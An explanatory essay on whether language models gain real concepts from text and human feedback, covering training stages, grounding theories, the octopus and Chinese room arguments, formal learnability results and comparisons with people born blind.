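# Do language models acquire conceptual understanding from text and human feedback?

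## What the question asks and how the models are trained

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train the network on a huge body of writing, then adjust it until it follows instructions and gives answers that people like. These models can explain jokes, write programs and answer questions on nearly any subject, but researchers disagree about what that shows. Some think that a network which predicts text well enough must learn the concepts behind the text, and that these concepts refer to the same things people talk about, such as dogs, debts and rainstorms. Others think the network learns to use words skillfully without connecting them to the world.

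A *representation* is the pattern of numbers inside a model that stands for a word, sentence or situation. A *concept* is a representation that lets a system sort, infer and act across many cases of one kind of thing. Someone with the concept of a strawberry can tell strawberries from raspberries, expects one left in the sun to spoil, and knows what to do with a bowl of them. Reciting a definition is much weaker evidence of having the concept. Long before chatbots, scientists built tests for concepts in infants, animals and patients recovering from brain injury. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk in cognitive science, recommends those tests for AI and suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that is right, one success is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a child, because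 the model may lack the abilities that normally accompany it.

### Predicting the next word

Take the unfinished sentence "The boy ate the", an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it gives every token a probability of coming next. Suppose it gives "apple" 5 percent, and the next word in the training text is in fact "apple". The training procedure then nudges the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, so that "apple" becomes a little more probable after those words and the other tokens a little less. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself supplies the right answer. Formally, training looks for the parameters Θ that maximise

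L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model may use. Developers run this over trillions of tokens. The stage is called *pretraining*, and its product is a *base model*.

A network computes with numbers, so each token has to become a vector, a list of numbers. The oldest way to build a word's vector is to count how often other words appear near it. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, the vector for "cherry" might hold 442 in the column for "pie" and 2 in the column for "computer". The vector for "strawberry" has a similar profile, so the two point in nearly the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them measures how close they are. Modern networks learn much shorter vectors as a by-product of prediction, but words that appear in similar contexts still end up near each other.

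A word can need more than one vector, because a river bank and a savings bank have little in common. Current models use a design called the transformer, which computes a new vector for each word in its context. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the process for psychologists. The model has several dozen layers, and each layer computes an internal state for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets each state draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. In "The swimmer sat on the river bank", the state at "bank" therefore draws on "river" and "swimmer", and it would differ after a sentence about withdrawing money. The model predicts the next word from the state at the last position in the final layer. Researchers can record all of these states. They can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect some fact from them. In an *intervention*,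 they change the states to see whether the output changes as predicted.

No cherry enters this process at any point. The closeness of "cherry" and "strawberry" comes entirely from how people write about fruit.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. It continues past the answer because pretraining rewarded it for writing like a web page, and web pages seldom stop there.

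In *instruction tuning*, developers collect example requests with good answers and continue training the model to predict the next token on those examples. The model picks up the format of a conversation and the habit of following requests.

*Human feedback training* relies on the fact that people can compare two answers more easily than they can write a perfect one. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states it, turns two scores into a probability:

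P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50 percent. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

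Each judgement by a rater gives the model very little information. A rater who knows that an answer is false can mark it down, which conveys a fact about the world to the model in the form of a ranking. Raters also reward tone and length, and Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. According to van Duijn and colleagues, developers increasingly have a stronger model compare the answers instead of a person, because human annotation is a bottleneck.

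*Training on checkable rewards* uses a program instead of human preferences to judge the model's answers. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem or a programming task, and the program checks whether the result is right or the code compiles. Correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, and training favours the answers that scored higher than the others.

### Why the pure case is hard to find

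The original question is about text and human feedback, but today's leading models also learn from images, tool use and checkable rewards. Small models have also moved beyond text. Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, present a Google model that runs on a laptop and takes more than text as input. The term "large language model" has broadened too, and van Duijn and colleagues use it, depending on context, for systems that process images, computer code and tool commands. Training has also shifted toward reinforcement learning. Chan (2025), in *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, points out that xAI used half of Grok 4's training computation for it. Chan considers the rewards a meaningful kind of grounding, but grants that models still lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people.

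When a current chatbot handles the concept of a shadow well, nobody can tell from that alone whether it learned the concept from text or from photographs. To separate the two, researchers can study text-only models, but these now tend to be older or smaller than the best systems, so a failure may be due only to size. Or they can compare the same model before and after each training stage.

Commercial products do not give researchers the access they need to compare training stages. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that a closed model comes without its base model, so researchers cannot separate the effect of later training from every other difference between that model and its rivals. Its main tests use open models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families, whose developers published a copy (a "checkpoint") after each stage. More such releases keep appearing. For instance,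 *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents training on the chipmaker AMD's platforms, with checkpoints from pretraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

Laubrock compared six base models with their finished versions, testing whether a probe could read a fact off each model's internal states and whether the model's own answer used that fact. When the task was to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true, probes were nearly perfect in every model. Several base models answered badly, but later training corrected their answers. On a harder task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, later training on average made the answers worse, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the answers got worse during instruction tuning. A model's answers alone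 are therefore weak evidence that it lacks a concept or that tuning taught it one.

Images can also influence text-only models indirectly. Developers often fill instruction-tuning data with answers from larger "teacher" models, many of which have trained on images. This probably matters less than it seems, because the people who wrote the pretraining text could also see, and in both cases the model receives only words.

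### Four senses of "understanding"

Two researchers can interpret the same clean experiment in opposite ways. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, trace many such disputes to the word "understanding". They start by asking for precision about who understands what. "Do language models understand language?" could be about the whole class of transformer models, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and the person prompting it together. "Language" needs the same precision, since understanding word meanings is different from understanding English grammar.

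Their main example has two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed distances for a finite set of times and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula ignores air resistance, so it misses some real measurements that the table gets right. On one assessment, LOOK-UP scores 83 percent and EQUATION 76 percent.

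Two imaginary scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark holds that performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode holds that performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and concludes that EQUATION understands them better because it contains the dependence of distance on time, which the table at best implies. They agree on both percentages, so rerunning the same assessment would not settle their disagreement.

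Chen and colleagues sort the possible answers into two core accounts and two further requirements that a person may add to either.

On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right representations or procedures. This immediately favours EQUATION. Deciding which internal properties count is difficult, and so is finding them, since decoding methods can mislead. The properties must also affect what the system does. Few people would say that someone who constantly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

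**What it can do.** On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, and most AI benchmarks fit this view. The account need not favour LOOK-UP, because only EQUATION has an answer for a time that is missing from the table. An ability account that requires generalisation therefore reaches the same verdict as Dr Decode, but for a different reason. The difficulty is inferring a general ability from a finite test. Models overfit to popular benchmarks, and a measure becomes worse evidence when developers optimise for it. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored within the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. In a law student, that score would suggest legal understanding, because in people it tends to come with wider abilities and some experience. Nobody had shown that GPT-4's score came with the same abilities and experience.

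An etiological requirement concerns the history that connects a system to its subject matter. When an image classifier labels a photograph "class 949", for example, the label is about strawberries because the training pictures for that class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. LOOK-UP does somewhat better by this standard. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal tie to falling objects, air resistance included, but the tie is too narrow for us to say that it understands gravity. One of the main disputes is whether the long chain from the world through human writers to a language model is a good enough history.

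On a phenomenological view, some understanding requires feeling. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not felt it, even if she knows the word. There is no widely accepted measure of experience, in machines or anything else, and requiring it does not help to distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION.

Chen and colleagues do not choose one sense over the others. The first three senses matter most for whether models acquire concepts that connect to the world, and experience is a separate question. A concept, as defined above, combines an internal state with abilities, and its connection to the world depends largely on history.

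### Five kinds of grounding

The usual word for a connection to the world is "grounding", and people use it for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to a thing in the world, as the name "Paris" or a map of Paris connects to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to perception and action, as "football" connects to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick.
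- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" and "male".
- *Communicative grounding* is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by a word.
- *Epistemic grounding* connects words to a store of facts, such as a medical database.

The two philosophers argue that referential grounding is the basic kind because the other kinds all leave the same gap. Sensorimotor grounding ties the word "dog" to an image of a dog, but inside a computer the image is another vector, and something still has to make that vector about dogs. Definitions lead only to more words, a database entry needs a meaning of its own, and two speakers can agree on a meaning only if they already have meanings. The philosophers allow an exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

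If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to refer to things. They argue that human feedback training can supply what is needed. But in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they stress that a system can have internal states with content and still lack a mind, consciousness or an understanding of language. People can also refer to things without rich perceptual knowledge of them. For example, someone blind from birth can talk about the colour red without ever having seen it.

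The table below matches the main kinds of evidence to the senses of understanding they can address. None of them measures experience.

| Kind of evidence | Sense it can address | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models' and people's judgements | What the system can do | Whether similar judgements come from similar concepts |
| Tests of using a concept as well as defining it | What the system can do | What produces the success |
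| Probes and interventions | What is inside; interventions also test whether it affects the output | Whether the representation refers to anything in the world |
| Representational similarity between text-trained and image-trained systems | What is inside | Whether a shared structure amounts to reference |
| Training experiments that add or withhold images or feedback | How the system came by its abilities | Which kind of history is good enough |
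| The record of scaling | What the system can do | Which part of the training deserves the credit |

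## Arguments that text alone cannot teach meaning, and the replies

Some critics think no experiment is needed to show that a text-only model cannot learn meaning, however large it grows. They argue that meaning connects words to things, and the model receives only words. Philosophers made versions of this argument long before language models existed, and researchers still disagree about it. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

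### The Chinese room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person inside looks up the characters by their shape and passes back the ones the rules prescribe. The replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet the person inside understands no Chinese. A computer program also handles symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

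The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in 1990 that Searle was not entitled to assume his crucial premise, that handling symbols by rule can never amount to meaning. They considered that an empirical question. Language models make it more pressing because they learn their rules from an enormous amount of human writing instead of being given them by a programmer, and it is not obvious what else they learn in the process.

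In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meanings of their own, beyond those that people read into them. This question is known as the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up a word and find only more words they didn't understand. Harnad argued that some words must connect directly to things, through the ability to perceive, sort and handle them, and that definitions can then supply the rest. For example, a child who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from one sentence.

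Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, used category theory to argue that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They argue that people reach claims about the world by interpreting content that is already grounded for them, while models reach similar claims by another route. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, also still holds that models lack grounding, despite their fluency. He distinguishes two tests. T2 requires passing for a person in written conversation, and T3 also requires a robot's ability to act on the things that words name. On Harnad's account, models pass T2 by "cheating" with a superhuman quantity of text, all written by people who had T3 abilities. He argues that the models themselves have no direct grounding, which their definitions would need as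 a base.

If Harnad is right, no conversation transcript could show that a model is grounded. But anyone who accuses the model of cheating also concedes that the writings of grounded people preserve much of what those people know. The disagreement is about whether a very large web of words can fix any meanings when none of the words is directly tied to the world.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

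The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. The paper grew out of a Twitter argument in 2018, which Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, and it won a prize at that year's main conference in the field. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation

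M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Someone who says "Open the window!" intends the listener to do something to a particular window, so the intent concerns something outside language. To understand an expression is to get from e back to i. Bender and Koller also allow for a *standing meaning*, the part that stays the same whenever people use the expression.

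Bender and Koller call the observable side of language *form*, such as marks on paper or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. A model in pretraining receives many expressions but never one paired with the speaker's intent, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

Bender and Koller's thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate desert islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at finding statistical patterns, but it starts with no English and cannot see either island. After listening for a long time, O can predict very accurately how B will answer A. It has also noticed that some words appear in similar contexts and are roughly interchangeable. O then cuts the cable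 and starts answering A in B's place.

O can manage small talk, because notes about how the day went serve mainly to keep A company, and any coherent reply will do. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks B for experiences and improvements. O cannot build the catapult because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A may be satisfied, but according to Bender and Koller that is because A alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say O fails here, because a useful answer requires connecting words to sticks and bears and working out what someone could do with them.

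In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave this picture of language models its lasting name, the "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability without reference to what they mean. Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, used the phrase to describe the incoherence that even the best models of the day lapsed into. But they thought scepticism about future models might be premature, since they knew of no definitive reason why those models could not come to understand language.

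Bender and Koller also describe two narrower tests that don't require judging a conversation. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. It then has to say what a given program would output. In the second, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two. It then has to answer questions such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Bender and Koller expect both models to fail, because their training never connected the form to what it is about.

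Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably work out the meaning of Java from the unit tests in real Java code. These are short pieces of code that check whether other code gives the right result. For example, a line asserting that `add(2, 3)` equals 5 supplies both an input and its output. But they argue that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that the learner would then have partial grounding as well as form.

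The other concession concerns programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller say that if these programs became as accurate as those that learn from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They reply that accurate translation may not require understanding. The drawback of this reply is that it saves their conclusion by ruling out translation as evidence against it.

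### Does the conclusion follow?

On Bender and Koller's definition, a corpus of text contains no pairs (e, i) of expression and intent. A learner might still work out the pairs from the text, because learners often recover things that their data do not contain. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that an astronomer can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's path, because gravity produced the path. In the same way, people's intents produced the text. Bender and Koller's argument therefore also needs the premise that text carries too little information about the intents behind it for a learner to recover them. The octopus story makes this premise feel obvious but gives no argument for it.

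The definition also makes meaning hard to acquire for a reason that has little to do with text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the dispute to an older distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression has in a language, and speaker meaning, which is what someone intends to communicate by using it. A model might have no intentions, and so never mean anything in the speaker's sense, but still have learned what "coconut" means in English.

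Another reply is that the octopus, O, learns from a much narrower range of text than a language model does. O hears two people chatting, while a training corpus contains encyclopaedias, physics textbooks, instructions for building catapults, survivors' accounts of bear attacks, arguments in which one person corrects another, and programs printed next to their output. All of this is text, but the phrase "text alone" gives a poor idea of what it covers. If A and B had spent ten years sending each other the contents of a public library, O would probably have some ideas about the bear.

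Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and it did badly. In 2023 the computer scientist Anders Søgaard reported that language models gave decent advice on both the catapult and the bear, so the two examples were wrong as predictions of what a system can say after learning from text. Søgaard also argued that many fluent English speakers could not design a coconut catapult, so the example tests experience more than understanding of language.

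O still faces the simpler problem on the beach. If someone puts a coconut, a mango and a coil of rope in front of O and asks for the coconut, O's skill with the word seems useless, because it has never seen any of these objects. The main replies to Bender and Koller differ on this case. One is that O lacks only part of the word's meaning, another is that picking out the coconut was never necessary for understanding the word, and a third is that O might be able to pick it out after all.

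### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill deny that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has no object to point at. Nobody has ever seen an "aphid-sized accordion", but the phrase is easy to understand. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, and people once used them without knowing they named the same thing.

Even an ordinary concept like that of a postage stamp cannot come from a stored list of referents, because you would recognise stamps of kinds you had never considered before. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, make them larger than a house for very big parcels, or sell stamps that exist only online. Intelligent ants might use a pheromone as a stamp. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. *Conceptual role theory* holds that the meaning of "stamp" lies in these connections with payment,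 letters and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too, and nobody had to be told that you could buy stamps with a card.

A corpus is rich in relations of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill treat whether prediction is enough to discover them as an empirical question, and they warn against guessing the answer from the training data. They draw a comparison with AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold was given no zinc ions in training, but it often arranges the surrounding parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. They also cite mathematical results on reconstructing the geometry of a high-dimensional system from a single measurement followed over time. Text might similarly be a thin record of thought from which a learner could recover some of the original. These examples show that intuition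 is a bad guide to what a learner can recover, but they do not establish how much a language model does recover.

So the octopus has some parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, including what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. They expect that perception and action would make a model's concepts more like ours.

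Harnad's dictionary is a serious problem for this view. If "stamp" gets its meaning from "letter" and "letter" from "stamp", the definitions are circular, and adding more words only makes the circle larger. Piantadosi and Hill reply that having the right relations lets you determine the reference, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam devised a case in which it does not. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both said the same things about "water" and drew the same inferences from it. The conceptual roles matched, but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

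Piantadosi and Hill say that people revised what "water" refers to when they discovered its composition. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think this kind of answer is plainly wrong. In their view, the word already referred to H₂O before scientists discovered what water was made of. If they are right, something other than conceptual role must determine what at least some words refer to.

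### Reference through a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen think that words refer to things because of the history of their use. In their example, ants crawling over the sand at a picnic happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

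Suppose that Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and that it contained this mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. His message is still about Peano, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. He did not need any experience of Peano, true beliefs about him, or the ability to tell him from Gödel. Philosophers call the view that a word's reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head *externalism*.

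A language model trained on the same sentence received a string with the same history. That answers the claim that models get only form, because people have already used the strings in a corpus to refer to things. A speaker's word can also refer to things the speaker cannot recognize. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and many English speakers can't either. When one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" must still refer to beeches. Likewise, O's failure to pick out a coconut on a beach does not prove that its word "coconut" refers to nothing.

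The answer now depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen consider two possible requirements for membership that a model might not meet. The first is the ability to draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but language models are best at connections between words. The second is an intention to use a word as others use it. They reject demanding versions of this requirement, because a small child refers to things without ever thinking about reference or communities. They take seriously a weaker version, an implicit intention to go along with the community's use, and leave open whether models can have one.

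*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects to this use of externalism. Externalism shows that a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. But Luke intended to talk about whoever the name belonged to, and the example doesn't show that he could have referred to that person without intending to. Putnam's and Luke's cases are therefore compatible with the view that reference requires intention.

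Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and somehow learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer. The example is a persuasive case that words can refer even when their user is isolated from the world, but Izzy is a person who wants to get out, so it doesn't help settle the dispute about intention.

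Mandelkern and Linzen claim only to have removed one argument against reference in models. They also ask whether the *words* refer, which is different from asking whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. A word can refer in this sense even if its user understands very little about what it refers to. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, but nobody would say that Luke understands who Peano was. Similarly, a model could inherit reference for its entire vocabulary and still have very poor concepts.

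### Shared structure

Søgaard's reply is bolder, because it implies that O might be able to find the coconut. Søgaard imagines a radio that picks up only talk programmes and has a pattern-learning module and a one-pixel camera. From the talk, it learns that "violet" and "purple" appear in very similar contexts and that "yellow" and "turquoise" do not. In time, its map of colour words comes to resemble how people perceive colours. The camera gives it a second map, of pixel values. If the two maps have the same shape, the radio can align them to match each word to its colour without labelled examples.

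Suppose, for example, that the distances between three colour words are 1 for red–orange, 4 for orange–blue and 4.5 for red–blue. The camera records three colours, P, Q and R, with distances of 1 for P–Q, 4 for Q–R and 4.5 for P–R. Only one assignment fits all three distances, with P as red, Q as orange and R as blue. If every distance were 2, all six possible assignments would fit equally well, and the method could not match the words to the colours. The method works only if the structure is uneven enough to fit in one way and people's talk preserves that structure. Experiments that match text to unpaired images test how far both conditions hold.

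Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that even if a model's internal structure matches the structure of colours, the match is not enough for the model to represent them. Such matches are everywhere. Distances between points of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent the asteroids. Williams therefore adds two requirements. The model's processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, so that changing the structure changes what the model does, and the match with the outside structure must explain why the model succeeds at its task.

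A text-only model might rely on a match between its internal states and the statistics of words, rather than a match with the world. People talk about colours in ways that reflect how colours look, so a model that tracked only the talk would end up with a map of colours as a side effect. Williams proposes testing the two explanations on cases where facts and word patterns differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to fit the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then alter them to fit the common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

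What counts as "helping" depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people had not heard. A model that answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but still right about what people are likely to write. According to Williams, pretraining gives a model the task of predicting text, and human feedback can give it the task of answering correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this idea central to their own theory. A base model might still use a map of the real world to predict text, and researchers can test whether a particular model does so by intervening on it.

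### What a perfect learner could recover

Bender and Koller's argument rests on the claim that text does not contain enough information for a learner to recover meaning. Mathematicians can examine this claim if they specify what the learner sees and what it has to recover.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) start from the concession about unit tests and give the learner as much help as possible. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets a true answer. No real corpus provides this much information. The learner must then build a representation of each expression that lets a second procedure, which can't ask any more questions, tell whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

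This is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property called *strong transparency* in the paper. In a language of sums, for example, the learner represents "2+6" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asking whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", and the learner stores its position in the list. The first match for "5+3" is also "8", so both sums get the same number and the second procedure treats them as equal. The first match for "5+4" is "9", so that sum gets a different number. The learner can therefore tell exactly which expressions have the same value without ever finding out what eight is.

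Programming languages do not work like this, because a variable can have different values in different places. The paper constructs a family of small programs, each containing an ordinary number n and a secret number M. The function `leq()` returns True if n is smaller than M and False otherwise. M may be infinite, in which case `leq()` always returns True. Suppose a learner checks whether `leq()` equals True for various values of n up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. The learner has not tried n = 1,001, where `leq()` would return True in the first case and False in the second. If the learner tries it and the answer is yes again, the same problem arises at a higher number. No finite set of questions is enough, so the learner cannot build a representation that is right in every context.

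This result proves impossibility, but only for a learner that must make no mistakes over an unlimited range of contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. They also say that their proof doesn't cover natural languages, although they expect those to be harder because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on a situation the text never describes.

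A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reached a more encouraging result by studying entailment instead. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. Nobody labels entailments in a corpus, but if people choose what to say partly according to what they believe, entailments should affect which sentences follow which.

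The simplest version assumes speakers who pick at random, with equal chances, from everything they believe true, including the option of stopping. For such speakers,

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, each with probability 1/3. Speakers know which, and they have two sentences: A, "John has at least two cats", and B, "John has a cat". With no cats, a speaker can only stop. With one cat there are two options, B or stopping, and with two cats there are three: A, B or stopping.

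A text can begin with AB only if John has two cats, so the probability of AB is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. AA has the same probability, so A entails B. BA also requires two cats and has probability 1/27, but BB can occur with one cat as well, so its probability is 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9) = 13/108, more than three times as high. B therefore does not entail A. Someone who knew only the probabilities of texts, and not what a cat is or what "two" means, could work out both facts.

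Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as in the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation, and who address a listener who takes in everything the first time. Writing $ for the end of a text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Roughly, saying y after x is then as pointless as saying y twice.

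The theorem is about an *ideal* language model, one that has every probability exactly right. Estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text GPT-3 trained on, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A neural network can generalise to sentences it has never seen, so it need not rely on counting. But the formula uses the probability of saying the same thing twice, which is rare in writing, and ordinary training penalises a model little for getting rare cases wrong. The paper expresses doubt that the test would work on the models of the time.

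*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The score distinguished entailments from other pairs well above chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one expected. The theory predicted that entailed sentences would be unlikely to follow, and on most of the material they were more likely. On the broad collections, the score worked better for models that were better at predicting text. In Pythia-12b, a model with public checkpoints, the signal grew during training and rose sharply at around a billion tokens.

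Real people are less efficient than the speakers in the theory because they restate and explain themselves. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, about 0.2 to 1.9 percent of sentences already followed from the five sentences before them. By a conservative estimate, Grice's ideal speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in ten thousand.

The models had therefore learned a pattern in how people use sentences that depends on what the sentences mean, and whose direction the theorists had got wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that form carries no information about meaning. But it does not resolve the coconut example, because entailment relates sentences to other sentences, and on Twin Earth every sentence about water has the same entailments as it does here.

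## Comparing model concepts with those of sighted and blind people

People blind from birth have never seen colour, just as Bender and Koller's octopus has never seen a coconut, so most of what they know about colour has to come from other people's words. They therefore show how much a mind can learn from language about something it cannot perceive, and researchers can compare language models with them as well as with sighted people.

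### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand light or colour. Such a person might learn to call marigolds yellow and still think yellow was a texture. But Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in 1985, knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only eyes can detect them.

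Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has tested adults in more detail. For *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the researchers gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, such as crow and swan, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked all the pairs identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

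Blind and sighted participants agreed most about shape, which is the hardest to put into words, and least about colour, which is the easiest. We would expect the opposite if blind people were remembering what sighted people tell them, for instance that elephants are grey. Kim and colleagues measured how easy each property is to describe by asking the sighted participants to label their own piles. On an index where 1 means that everyone used the same words, colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11.

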